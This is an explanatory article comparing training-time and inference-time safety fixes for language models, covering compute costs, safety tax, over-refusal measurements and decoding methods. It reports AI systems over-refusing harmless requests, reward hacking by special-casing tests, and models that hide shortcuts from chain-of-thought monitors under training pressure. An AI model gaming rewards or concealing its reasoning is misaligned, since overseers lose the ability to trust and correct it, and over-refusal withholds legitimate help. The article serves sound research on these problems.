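# Costs and side effects of safety interventions made at inference time and in training

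## Where a safety fix can be placed and how its cost is counted

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting one small piece at a time. The companies that build these models train them on very large collections of text, and most of them then try to make the result safe: the model should decline to help someone make a nerve agent, for example, and still help with chemistry homework. They have two broad ways to do this. A training-time fix changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training sets and that govern how the model responds to any text. An inference-time intervention leaves the weights alone and acts while the model is running. ("Inference" is the field's word for running a trained model.)

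Safety fixes have drawbacks whether they are made at inference time or in training. They can use extra computing, make the model worse at unrelated tasks, or lead it to refuse harmless requests. Which of these happens, and how badly, depends a good deal on where in the system the fix is made.

### The path of one request

Suppose a user types "Which cleaning products are dangerous to mix?" Software on the server places the question after any standing instructions from the deployer, whoever runs the model and offers it to users. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, has 28. Each layer uses its weights to compute new lists from the old ones, and a mechanism called attention lets it use the lists for earlier tokens when computing the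 list for each token. The numbers between the layers are called activations, and one pass through all the layers is called a forward pass.

The last layer gives a score to every token in the model's vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. If token i has score z_i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T, the temperature, is a setting that the deployer can choose. At a low temperature the highest-scoring token nearly always wins, and a higher one gives unlikely tokens more of a chance. The software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs another forward pass to get the next. An answer about bleach and ammonia might take two hundred passes.

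A safety fix can act at four places on this path.

| Place | What the fix does | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Further training, or filtered training data, makes safe behaviour part of the model | The weights and the means to train them |
| Activations | Software adds or subtracts a direction during the forward pass (activation steering) | The weights, and serving software that allows the change |
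| Choice of token | Software alters the probabilities, or picks between whole candidate replies | Usually the probabilities, sometimes the activations too |
| Around the model | A classifier reads the prompt or the reply and can stop it | The text alone |

A probe, which is a very small classifier that reads activations the model has already computed, belongs in the last row because it changes nothing inside the model, even though its input comes from there. Deployers can also write safety rules into their standing instructions to the model. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) treats the input as a separate place to intervene, alongside the weights and the activations, and compares methods on eight criteria, including reversibility. Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) is hard to undo, while a deployer can switch off most inference-time interventions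 immediately. This helps a developer who has made a mistake, but it also lets the person running the model remove a safeguard they don't want.

### Who can reach which part

The developer trains the model, the deployer runs it, and the user types the requests. One company often fills more than one of these roles. Anthropic, for example, develops the Claude models and runs the Claude.ai chat service. With a hosted model, the weights stay on servers that the developer or its cloud partners control, and everyone else sends text over a network. A business that builds an app on a hosted model can write instructions and screen the model's inputs and outputs, but it cannot read or change the activations. Pan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models*, note that methods that act during decoding, when the model writes its reply, often need access to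 the model's internals and so do not work on closed systems.

Anybody can download an open-weight model. A hospital or start-up that runs one on its own machines controls every row of the table and can add or remove safeguards. However, *Guardrails and Security for LLMs* (2025), a tutorial from the computational linguistics conference ACL, points out that steering works only if the software that serves the model supports it.

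The developer pays for safety training, the deployer pays for every token served, and the user deals with delays and mistaken refusals. When a developer publishes a model's weights, whoever runs the model pays for any inference overhead and decides whether to accept it.

### The measures

The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that the model answers. It sounds simple, but Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how much depends on the details. The rate usually counts goals, such as getting instructions for a phishing site, and an attacker who has more tries at each goal will score higher against the same model. If every try works with probability p, at least one of K tries works with probability

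1 − (1 − p)^K

If each try has a 0.01 probability of success, 392 tries, the number allowed in one published comparison, give a 98% chance of at least one success. In a test on Llama 2 7B, an older Meta model that refuses readily, asking each harmful question 50 times at a high temperature gave a success rate of 83% without any jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safety training). The best jailbreak in an earlier study of that model scored 88%, though with a different judge.

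The other difficulty is the judge, the person or program that decides whether each reply counts as a success. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and put them to three models. A judge that looked only for stock refusal phrases gave a success rate of 96.0%. A language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were gave 2.7%. The researchers read 50 replies from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which contains no refusal phrase but doesn't help an attacker. Even a fairly accurate judge can mislead. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each fail on half of the attacks and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge overcounts failures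 for one system and undercounts them for the other.

The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless test requests that a model refuses. The test sets for it mostly contain harmless questions that look risky, like the one about cleaning products. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured over-refusal and unsafe answers to harmful requests in 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation between them (r = −0.032). Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of harmless requests and gave unsafe answers to 0.30% of harmful ones. DeepSeek-R1-7B's rates were 0.26% and 29.71%. Airavata, a Hindi model, did badly on both, at 40.70% and 11.70%, while Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1% on both. You can therefore infer very little about a model's safety from a high over-refusal rate. These tests also word each question only one way, and *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025)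 points out that they miss refusals that appear or vanish when someone rephrases the request.

A single model can still have a trade-off even though the correlation is missing across different models. Making a classifier's threshold stricter blocks more attacks but also more innocent questions. The chosen setting is called the operating point, and two systems are comparable only at the same operating point. For this reason, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, adjusted classifier systems to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of real chatbot conversations before comparing their resistance to attacks.

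The safety tax is the fall in a model's scores on capability benchmarks after safety training. These benchmarks are sets of questions with known answers in subjects such as mathematics, science and programming. A model's average score can stay the same while the model gets worse at something the benchmarks don't test, such as telling users when they are wrong.

Inference overhead is the extra computation or waiting time per reply, and one can increase without the other. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) lists the time before the first word appears as a requirement separate from total cost. A classifier that can only judge a complete reply may add little computation, but the user sees nothing until the reply is finished.

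Reporting only one measure can make almost any safety fix look good. A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero and be cheap to run, while one with no safeguards would do very well on the three measures other than attack success rate.

### The break-even sum

Computation is the easiest of these to put into a formula. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard approximation that a model with N parameters (weights) needs about 6N arithmetic operations for each token of training text and about 2N for each token it processes in use. Processing a token takes about 2N operations because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. Training takes three times as many because it also requires a backward pass through the layers to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic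 as the forward pass.

Safety training on D tokens therefore costs about 6ND operations, and the developer pays once. An inference-time intervention with overhead f, as a fraction of the normal serving cost, adds 2Nf operations to every token for as long as the model is in service. After S served tokens the two bills are equal:

6ND = 2Nf × S, so S = 3D / f

The break-even point doesn't depend on the size of the model. Sharma and colleagues put the overhead of Anthropic's first screening classifiers at 23.7%, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1% for their successors. If D is 100 million tokens, or roughly 100,000 example conversations of 1,000 tokens each, the break-even comes after about 1.3 billion tokens with f = 0.237 and after 30 billion with f = 0.01.

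In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) measured one NVIDIA B300, a current data-centre chip, generating 2,346 tokens a second for sixteen users of Qwen3-1.7B. At that rate, the chip would generate 1.3 billion tokens in about six days and 30 billion in about five months. Sardana and colleagues note that demand for a popular model can exceed billions of tokens a day. A large service could therefore pass even 30 billion within weeks, while a small deployer might never reach it.

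The fraction f also depends on the size of the guarded model. A classifier with n parameters that reads every token uses about 2n operations per token, so f is about n/N, where N is the number of parameters in the guarded model. The same classifier therefore adds proportionally more computation to a small model than to a large one. The calculation also assumes that the two fixes protect equally well, which only a direct test can establish.

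### What the sum leaves out

The formula leaves out the work of preparing training data. Somebody has to write or generate the 100 million tokens and check them, and Pan and colleagues count that labour among the main objections to fine-tuning. The formula also understates the work an inference-time intervention requires, because it leaves out setup. Anthropic's classifiers are fine-tuned language models, and Sharma and colleagues had to generate, vary and filter a large body of synthetic conversations to train them.

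Many developers train for safety with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, a scoring program grades them, and training shifts the weights towards the better ones. The 6ND estimate covers only the last step. The model changes with every update, so it has to write fresh replies each time, and *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, finds that this writing can take up most of the training time. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that it takes 70% of computing resources when replies run to 16,000 tokens. If that held for safety training, the total compute would be more than three times 6ND, and the break-even at f = 0.237 would move from 1.3 billion tokens to about 4.2 billion. Both papers are about training models to reason at length, whereas refusals are short, so the multiplier for safety training is probably smaller.

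Other omissions move the break-even point in the opposite direction. The 2N formula leaves out attention, which takes more compute as the conversation gets longer. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds a separate term for it. For Qwen3-1.7B, Manohararajah and Thangarasa count 1.72 billion multiply-and-add steps per token for the weights and another 1.88 billion for attention over 16,000 earlier tokens. At that length, each served token takes about twice the compute the formula assumes, though attention's share is smaller in larger models.

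The number of operations is also a poor guide to time and money. To write one token, the chip must fetch the weights and the stored results for all earlier tokens from memory, and it does very little arithmetic with each number it fetches. Engineers call this memory-bound serving. It leaves the arithmetic units largely idle, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). Reading a prompt is more efficient because all its tokens are available at once. Serving many users together also helps because the chip then fetches the weights once for all of them, as *Queueing, Predictions, and LLMs* (2025) explains. Sardana and colleagues estimate that a chip uses 40–60% of its arithmetic capacity during training and as little as about 1% while a model writes.

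This affects how to use the 23.7% figure, which Sharma and colleagues calculated from Anthropic's per-token prices. It is a share of a bill, so a fair comparison should apply it to the real cost of serving. The traffic they sampled averaged 19,323 prompt tokens and 607 reply tokens per exchange. Suppose the chip runs at 50% of capacity when training and reading prompts, and at 1% when writing replies. The replies are then 3% of the tokens but take about 60% of the chip time. The average token takes two and a half times as much chip time as the simple calculation assumes, so the break-even falls from 1.3 billion tokens to about half a billion. The correction would be smaller if many users shared each chip.

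Memory access also affects how much delay an intervention adds. Steering and probes do a little arithmetic on numbers the chip has already loaded. If a second model writes out a verdict, the chip must also load that model's weights for every token. Manohararajah and Thangarasa, who are designing a rival chip, attribute a further delay of more than a millisecond per token, regardless of model size, to the layers of software and programmable hardware in a general-purpose chip.

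Finally, the developer has to repeat safety training for each new release of the model. Any change to the weights can also alter behaviour that nobody meant to touch, so the developer has to repeat the whole set of tests. An external classifier can often be reused with the next model, but it needs re-testing too. Sharma and colleagues recommend keeping tests for old weaknesses, because a new version can be better overall and still have become vulnerable to one kind of attack. They estimate that people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to break a prototype in their own trial, and a count of operations leaves out this human work.

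## Changing the weights: safety training and what it costs in ability

Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests after pretraining, the long first round of training on general text. (Filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining text is also a training-time fix, but it removes knowledge instead of teaching the model when to refuse.)

### How training moves the weights

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. Somebody collects harmful requests and writes a good refusal for each, or has another model write it. The training program runs each request and refusal through the model, reads off the probability that the model gave to every token of the refusal, and computes a loss:

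L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log p_θ(reply | request)

Here θ stands for all the weights and N for the number of examples. The loss is high when the model found the refusals unlikely. A backward pass then works out the gradient g, a list of how much the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly, and the program moves every weight a little the other way:

θ ← θ − ηg

The learning rate η sets the step size. After a few passes through the examples, the model is much more likely than before to respond to a harmful request with the opening words of a refusal.

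Preference optimisation uses pairs of replies to the same request, a better one y⁺ and a worse one y⁻. The best-known version, direct preference optimisation, lowers this loss:

−log σ( β [ log(p_θ(y⁺)/p_ref(y⁺)) − log(p_θ(y⁻)/p_ref(y⁻)) ] )

The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and p_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before training. The loss falls as the safe reply becomes more probable, relative to the unsafe one, than it was under the frozen copy. A larger β keeps the trained model closer to that copy. Some decoding-time interventions aim for the same mathematical target without changing the weights.

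In reinforcement learning the model writes the replies itself. With group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common variant, it might write eight replies to one request. A grader gives each a reward r_i, and the program computes

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training makes replies with a positive A_i more probable and those with a negative A_i less probable. If all eight replies get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that request.

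Developers usually apply several of these methods in sequence, and it isn't obvious which contributes most to safety. In an informal research update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that most safety-relevant properties of Gemini models seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together. Reinforcement learning contributed less than the team had expected. The team does not extend the finding to other model families.

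All of these methods produce a set of weights with the same size and layout as the old one. The serving software runs it exactly as before, with no extra computation per token and no separate safety component for the deployer to install. The drawback is that the weights that now produce refusals also do the algebra. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, put this in a formula. Let g_s be the gradient of the safety loss and g_r the gradient of a loss on reasoning problems. One safety step changes reasoning performance by approximately

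η ⟨g_s, g_r⟩

where the angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If the gradients point in broadly the same direction, the safety step also helps with reasoning. If they conflict, it does damage, and many such steps add up.

### How large the tax can be

Some of the largest recorded losses in ability are in reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned s1.1-7B, an open reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, on three published safety datasets of about 1,000 examples each. They measured reasoning on four benchmarks covering graduate-level science, competition mathematics, school mathematics and general knowledge, and safety on three collections of harmful requests and jailbreaks.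 They repeated the training with rewritten versions of the same data.

| Safety dataset | Safe replies, original data | Reasoning, original data | Safe replies, rewritten data | Reasoning, rewritten data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 38.3% | 57.8% | – | – |
| DirectRefusal | 99.5% | 18.5% | 96.3% | 48.7% |
| STAR-1 | 98.4% | 40.7% | 98.1% | 44.1% |
| R1-ACT | 98.4% | 21.1% | 98.4% | 42.3% |

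With the original DirectRefusal data, the model's score in competition mathematics fell from 81.4% to 10.2%. A larger model from the same series, with 32 billion parameters, also fell, from 68.4% to 47.0% on a slightly different set of benchmarks. The exact scores call for some caution because the test allowed only 5,000 tokens for the chain of thought and the answer together. A model that writes a long chain of thought can run out of tokens and score zero on a problem it would have solved.

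The trained models also refused too often. Before training, s1.1-7B refused none of the harmless questions in XSTest, a standard over-refusal test. After training on DirectRefusal or STAR-1, it refused about half of them, often with a stock sentence copied from the training data.

Very little data is enough to train a model to refuse harmful requests. Training on ten examples from STAR-1 produced 98.2% safe replies, almost the same as training on the full dataset. Xie and colleagues conclude that the model already knew how to recognise harmful requests and that training mainly activated this knowledge. But ten examples are not enough to teach it which requests it should answer. The over-refusal rate was 56.2% after training on ten examples, all of them harmful, compared with 18.8% after training on the full R1-ACT dataset, which includes harmless requests.

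### Why it matters who wrote the examples

Another model or a person wrote the original refusals and the reasoning that leads up to them. For the table's last two columns, Xie and colleagues had s1.1-7B rewrite each text in its own words, then trained the model on the result. If a rewrite ran past 5,000 tokens or commented on the task, they used the original text instead.

Safety training does less harm to a model's other abilities when the model wrote the training examples itself, because supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in an example, including those that have nothing to do with safety. Text from another source contains many phrases and ways of arguing that are improbable under the model, so much of each update teaches it that source's style, which then affects its work on mathematics. When the model has written the text itself, most of the tokens are already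 probable, and more of the update can go toward teaching it when to refuse.

Rewriting recovered about three-quarters of the lost reasoning score with DirectRefusal and 58% with R1-ACT, but only a fifth with STAR-1. Xie and colleagues also trained on 600 examples and varied the share they had rewritten. Accuracy rose from 29.0% with none rewritten to 66.4% with all rewritten, and the model's answers to mathematics problems became more like those it gave originally. The similarity scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because a model that has begun to answer algebra questions with fragments of refusals will give answers that are both wrong and unlike its original ones, whatever the cause.

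*THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) trains a model only on replies the model wrote itself. The method adds an instruction before each harmful request, telling the model that the request is harmful and that it should refuse. The model then writes its reasoning and a refusal. It also answers harmless requests without the instruction. A separate safety classifier discards unsafe replies, and the model trains on the rest with the instruction removed.

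The instruction is necessary because a model that usually complies rarely produces a usable refusal. Lee and colleagues also tried a version without it that kept a request only if all five replies were safe. If a model refuses a request 20% of the time, all five replies will be refusals only 0.03% of the time, so the remaining requests are mostly ones the model already handled well. This version did not improve safety on Qwen3-8B.

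They also have a mathematical argument for self-written data. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Let α be the probability that the original model's reply to a given request passes the safety filter. For any set of training replies r that all pass,

KL(r ‖ p_ref) = −log α + KL(r ‖ p_ref⁺)

where p_ref⁺ is the original model's own output with the failing replies removed. Nobody can avoid the first term. The second is zero if the model trains on its own passing replies and positive for any other source. For a harmless mathematics question α might be 0.99. The unavoidable change is then about 0.01, and filtering can shift the average score of the replies by one percentage point at most. For a request that the model used to fulfil, α is small and the change is large, but there the developer wants a large change. The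 result applies to the training data, however, and imperfect training on good data can still do harm. The refusal instruction also pushes the refusals some distance from the ideal.

The experiments mostly agree with the theory. Qwen3-4B's rate of harmful answers on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, fell from 38.21% to 9.63%, while its average reasoning score rose from 74.47% to 77.18%. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, lost one point on its reasoning score and still answered 40.37% of the harmful requests. The clearest evidence about the data is that Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning score fell by 22.6 points when Lee and colleagues trained it on examples that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a model of similar size, had written under the same procedure.

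The reasoning in the refusals matters too. When Lee and colleagues removed it and kept only the refusal, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B became less safe and its reasoning score fell from 67.57% to 64.1%. They suspect that switching between thinking and not thinking disrupts the model's learned habits. This may partly explain why DirectRefusal, which attaches the same short thought to every refusal, was so damaging in the other study.

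### Rewards instead of examples

SAVeR² relies mainly on reinforcement learning. After a warm-up on 100 written examples, training rewards the model for assessing the request's safety in its reasoning, keeping both reasoning and answer free of harmful content, making the two agree, and offering useful advice alongside a refusal. Sun and colleagues call these rewards verifiable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reserves that word for rewards from a simple deterministic function, such as running a program to see whether it works. In SAVeR², another language model, GPT-4o, gives the safety scores using written guidelines for each request, so the rewards have the usual weaknesses of a model acting as judge.

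To protect reasoning, the method trains on mathematics, programming and general questions at the same time and compares the two gradients at every step. If they conflict, it replaces the safety gradient with

g_s − (⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) g_r

which removes the part that works against reasoning and leaves the rest. To a first approximation the safety step then cannot reduce reasoning performance. The guarantee covers only the abilities represented in the reasoning data, and small errors can build up over many steps.

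On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the average safety score rose from 44.03% to 92.80%, while average general ability fell only from 65.50% to 64.82%. Within that ability average, the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, fell further, from 39.76% to 33.73%. The gradient correction explains only part of the result. Without it, the model scored 90.60% instead of 93.06% on a set of 500 mathematics problems, a difference of about twelve problems. Ordinary GRPO with a single safety reward and no special protection lowered general ability by less than four points, probably because reinforcement learning, like ThinkSafe, trains the model on text it wrote itself.

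Differences of this size are hard to interpret. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark papers, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. One of the mathematics tests in SAVeR² has 30 questions, so a single answer changes the score by 3.3 points.

### Is the tax inherent?

Lee et al. and Sun et al. both worked on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and used STAR-1 as a comparison. They measured ability on different benchmarks, so only the changes within each study are comparable.

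| Study and training | Harmful answers (StrongReject) | Harmless requests refused (XSTest) | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues: before training | 63.6% | 1.2% | 69.2% |
| Lee and colleagues: STAR-1 | 47.9% | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| Lee and colleagues: ThinkSafe | 41.9% | 0.4% | 69.6% |
| Sun and colleagues: before training | 49.8% | 3.0% | 65.5% |
| Sun and colleagues: STAR-1 | 1.1% | 30.0% | 61.5% |
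| Sun and colleagues: SAVeR² | 0.4% | 42.0% | 64.8% |

The two STAR-1 rows are the most informative because they share a dataset and a starting model, yet one study found a mild result and the other a drastic one. Lee and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) for every method they tested. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to some of them, which the developer can merge into the model before release. It probably changed the model much less than the training behind Sun and colleagues' figures did. The model in Sun and colleagues' study gave far fewer harmful answers, but it also refused far more harmless requests and lost more ability.

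The SAVeR² version with the best safety scores refused 42% of the harmless XSTest questions. When Sun and colleagues added harmless requests to the training, that rate fell to 10%, but harmful answers on StrongReject rose from 0.4% to 3.5%. Across three over-refusal tests, that version still refused 22.33% of harmless requests, compared with 4.67% before any safety training.

The collapse from 57.8% to 18.5% therefore comes mostly from unsuitable data and overly aggressive training. The strongest single result supporting this view is from Xie and colleagues, who trained s1.1-7B on rewritten data with a memory-saving form of LoRA. The model gave 98.7% safe replies and scored 59.2% on reasoning, slightly better than before. Training the same way on the original data left both almost unchanged, so the model had apparently learned nothing from it.

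Training that pushes harmful answers close to zero still seems to have some side effects, but in these experiments they show up more in refusals of harmless requests than in mathematics scores. ThinkSafe avoided both side effects on this model, but the model still answered two in five harmful requests. ThinkSafe did much better on Qwen3-8B, which was safer to begin with. Harmful answers on HarmBench fell from 35.05% to 9.14%, while over-refusal rose only from 0.4% to 1.2%. Lee and colleagues assume that a model already has some safety knowledge for ThinkSafe to draw out. There is little evidence from very large models. Sun and colleagues applied SAVeR² to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, whose score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 86.63% to 85.29%.

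### Warning signs that training can hide

A reasoning model's chain of thought is useful for supervising the model. In reinforcement learning, models sometimes earn the reward without doing the task, for example by special-casing the tests that a program must pass. Researchers call this reward hacking, and the model often writes in its chain of thought that it is about to do it. *CoT Monitoring* (OpenAI, 2025) reported that a language model reading the chain of thought caught reward hacking in programming tasks much better than one that could read only the actions and outputs.

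A model that is penalised whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut can avoid the penalty by no longer taking the shortcut or by taking it without mentioning it, and training rewards both equally. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's conclusion that direct pressure on the chain of thought can quickly produce models that hide their intent and keep misbehaving.

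While assessing Gemini 4 Argon, Google estimated the size of this effect by analysing an existing small training run in which the rewards had depended partly on the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results in a passage reproduced in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

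The 61% could be mistaken for a safety improvement. If the 26% rise means 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, silent shortcuts rose from about 11 to about 46, while the ones the model mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the grader did not receive the reasoning, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the change. The run was not part of any production model.

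The usual measures would not reveal this side effect, because a model can score well in mathematics, refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones while its chain of thought becomes less useful to the people monitoring it.

### Correcting a mistake

Anthropic accidentally trained on the chain of thought in models it later released. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, a technical error exposed the chain of thought to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error had already affected the earlier models Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood doubts that these accidents are the main reason Claude models reveal less of their thinking than OpenAI's do, and notes that Anthropic did not rely much on the chain of thought in its risk assessment.

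Finding an error like this can take little work. Redwood Research suggests reading 100 random samples of what the grader receives. With 8% of episodes affected, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. An earlier fault in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, so the same check would have had at most a 1% chance of finding one. Redwood Research estimates that a fairly reliable checking process would take a couple of person-weeks to set up.

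Repairing the model afterwards is harder. Each update changes a great many weights slightly, so developers can't simply find and delete the weights that store one bad lesson. They can go back to a copy saved before the error and repeat all the later training, or train the current model further and hope that this suppresses the bad lesson. The error can also pass to later models, because developers often use text from one model to start training the next. Redwood Research warns that successors could partly inherit a habit of hiding their reasoning this way.

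The amount of computation varies widely with the training method and model size. For Qwen3-0.6B, ThinkSafe took 3.05 hours on two data-centre chips, including the time to generate the training data, and GRPO took 21.3 hours. Sun and colleagues used 1,024 chips to train DeepSeek-R1 for 500 steps.

Any change to the weights also calls for re-testing. The harmless requests that Sun and colleagues added to reduce over-refusal also led the model to answer a larger number of harmful requests, which a test of over-refusal alone would have missed. A full set of tests is a lot of work. Google's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, for example, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, with outside testing for several of these.

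The last step is to deploy the new weights. The developer of a hosted model can replace it on its own servers, though businesses that built products on the old version will want to retest those products. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and ask people to switch. Copies people have already downloaded will keep working as before.

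## Changing the choice of words: interventions during decoding

A deployer who cannot change a model's weights can still change how the software picks words. These decoding-time interventions are closely related to safety training because both can target the same distribution of replies.

### The target they share with training

Let p₀(y|x) be the probability that the original model gives reply y to request x, and let r(x, y) be a reward that is high for safe, useful replies. Many forms of reinforcement learning look for a new distribution p that maximises

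E[r(x, y)] − β KL(p ‖ p₀)

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for drifting away from the original model, and β sets its size. At the best p, moving a little probability from one reply to another can't help, so r(x, y) − β log(p(y|x)/p₀(y|x)) must be the same for every reply. Solving for p gives

p*(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

where ∝ means that the right-hand side still needs rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose 5% of the replies to a request are harmful. If harmful replies have a reward of −3, safe ones have 0 and β is 1, the harmful share falls to about 0.26%. Replies with equal rewards keep their original proportions, so an ideal version of this method would not disturb anything the reward doesn't measure. Direct preference optimisation uses the same formula, solved for r.

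Nobody can compute p* directly, because the rescaling requires a sum over every possible reply. Training approximates it by changing the weights, while decoding methods approximate it separately for each request. The simplest decoding method samples several replies and keeps the one the reward model ranks highest, instead of using the reward model to guide training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as moving alignment from training time to inference time. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) uses the mathematics of constrained safety training to derive a score that weighs helpfulness against harm, then uses that score in existing decoding methods.

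### Mixing in a safer model

Zhangchen Xu and colleagues introduced SafeDecoding, one of the best-known decoding methods, in 2024. It runs the original model beside a copy fine-tuned for safety. Shen, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron*, give its rule for the next token as

p = p_b + α(p_e − p_b)

where p_b comes from the original model and p_e from the safer copy. Suppose the original model is about to begin its reply to a harmful request with "Sure" (90%) or "Sorry" (10%), and the safer copy gives 1% and 99%. With α = 0.5, the chance of "Sure" drops to 45.5%. The first words matter a great deal because a reply that begins with a refusal usually continues as one.

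Shen and colleagues tested SafeDecoding on Vicuna-7B, an older chat model with weak safety training. The success rate of GCG, an automated attack that adds optimised strings of text to a request, fell from 96% to 0%. The success rate of prefilling, where the attacker writes the first ten tokens of the model's reply, barely changed, from 66.7% to 65.8%. The side effects were large. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 81.5% to 68.7% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 93.2% to 82.3% for Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B also became easier to attack by prefilling, with the success rate rising from 2.7% to 11.8%. The result depends heavily on the data used to train the safer copy. When Shen and colleagues used a different safety dataset, GCG still succeeded against Vicuna 46% of the time.

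The weight α sets the trade-off between safety and usefulness. Shen and colleagues fixed it at a series of values and measured attack success, mathematical performance and answers to harmless but suspicious-looking requests. At high values, attacks failed much more often, but usefulness fell almost linearly as α increased. At low values, reducing α further made the model less and less safe and added little usefulness. They found no fixed value that did well on both safety and usefulness. They attribute this to a weight that can't adapt to the request and a correction that treats all tokens alike.

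Shen and colleagues' own method changes α and decides when to intervene. Before replying, the model rates the risk of the request, and the software sets α to 0.9 or 0.1. At each token, the software computes half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. It adds this to a running total that gradually decays, and corrects the token only when the total passes a threshold. With this method, Llama-3.1-8B scored 78.8% on GSM8K, and ten-token prefilling attacks succeeded 3.3% of the time, compared with 50.0% without a defence. The design protects ability more than it saves computation, because the software needs the second model's probabilities at every token to decide whether to intervene. They report its speed only against a rival defence, so the overhead over the undefended model is unknown.

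*Anchored Decoding* multiplies probabilities instead of averaging them. He, Hayase and colleagues (2026) designed it to stop models reproducing copyrighted books, but the mechanism could serve other purposes. The safe model p_s has seen only public-domain and openly licensed text, the risky model p_r is an ordinary one, and the next token comes from

p ∝ p_s^w × p_r^(1−w)

In the earlier example, w = 0.5 gives "Sure" a probability of 23% instead of 45.5%, because multiplication gives a very low probability in either model more influence on the result. The rule also has the same form as the target distribution, applied to one token at a time, with log(p_s/p_r) as the reward and 1/w as β.

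The software sets w separately for each token. It allows the mixture a limited divergence from the safe model, carries any unused allowance forward, and starts with a smaller allowance if the prompt looks like text the risky model has memorised. Together, these limits bound the whole reply's average divergence from the safe model, so the guarantee is only as good as that model. A reliable safe model is easier to obtain for copyright than for safety, because excluding a novel from the training data prevents a model from reciting it, while a model trained without jailbreaks may still be vulnerable to them.

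Mixing token by token normally requires the two models to share a vocabulary, which rules out many pairs. AlignBeam, a method from Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), avoids this requirement by converting each of the safer model's 50 most likely tokens to text and looking up the matching token in the other model's vocabulary. When the models come from different families, about 12% of the tokens have no single match, and the default version drops them.

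AlignBeam's standard setting works in three stages:

1. It mixes the two models' probabilities and takes the three likeliest first tokens.
2. It extends each of the three beginnings with further mixed tokens, to six in most tests.
3. The original model finishes all three replies alone, and a small judge model picks the safest.

Chawla and colleagues used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the safer model. Llama-3.1-8B, a base model without safety training, refused 17.5% of the harmful requests in AdvBench without the intervention and 94.4% with it. Its refusals of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard rose from 11.0% to 22.3%. They counted refusals by matching replies against a list of phrases that includes "harmful" and "illegal", so a helpful answer containing a warning can count as a refusal. A separate judge model found that the share of AdvBench replies without harmful content rose from 52.5% to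 98.3%.

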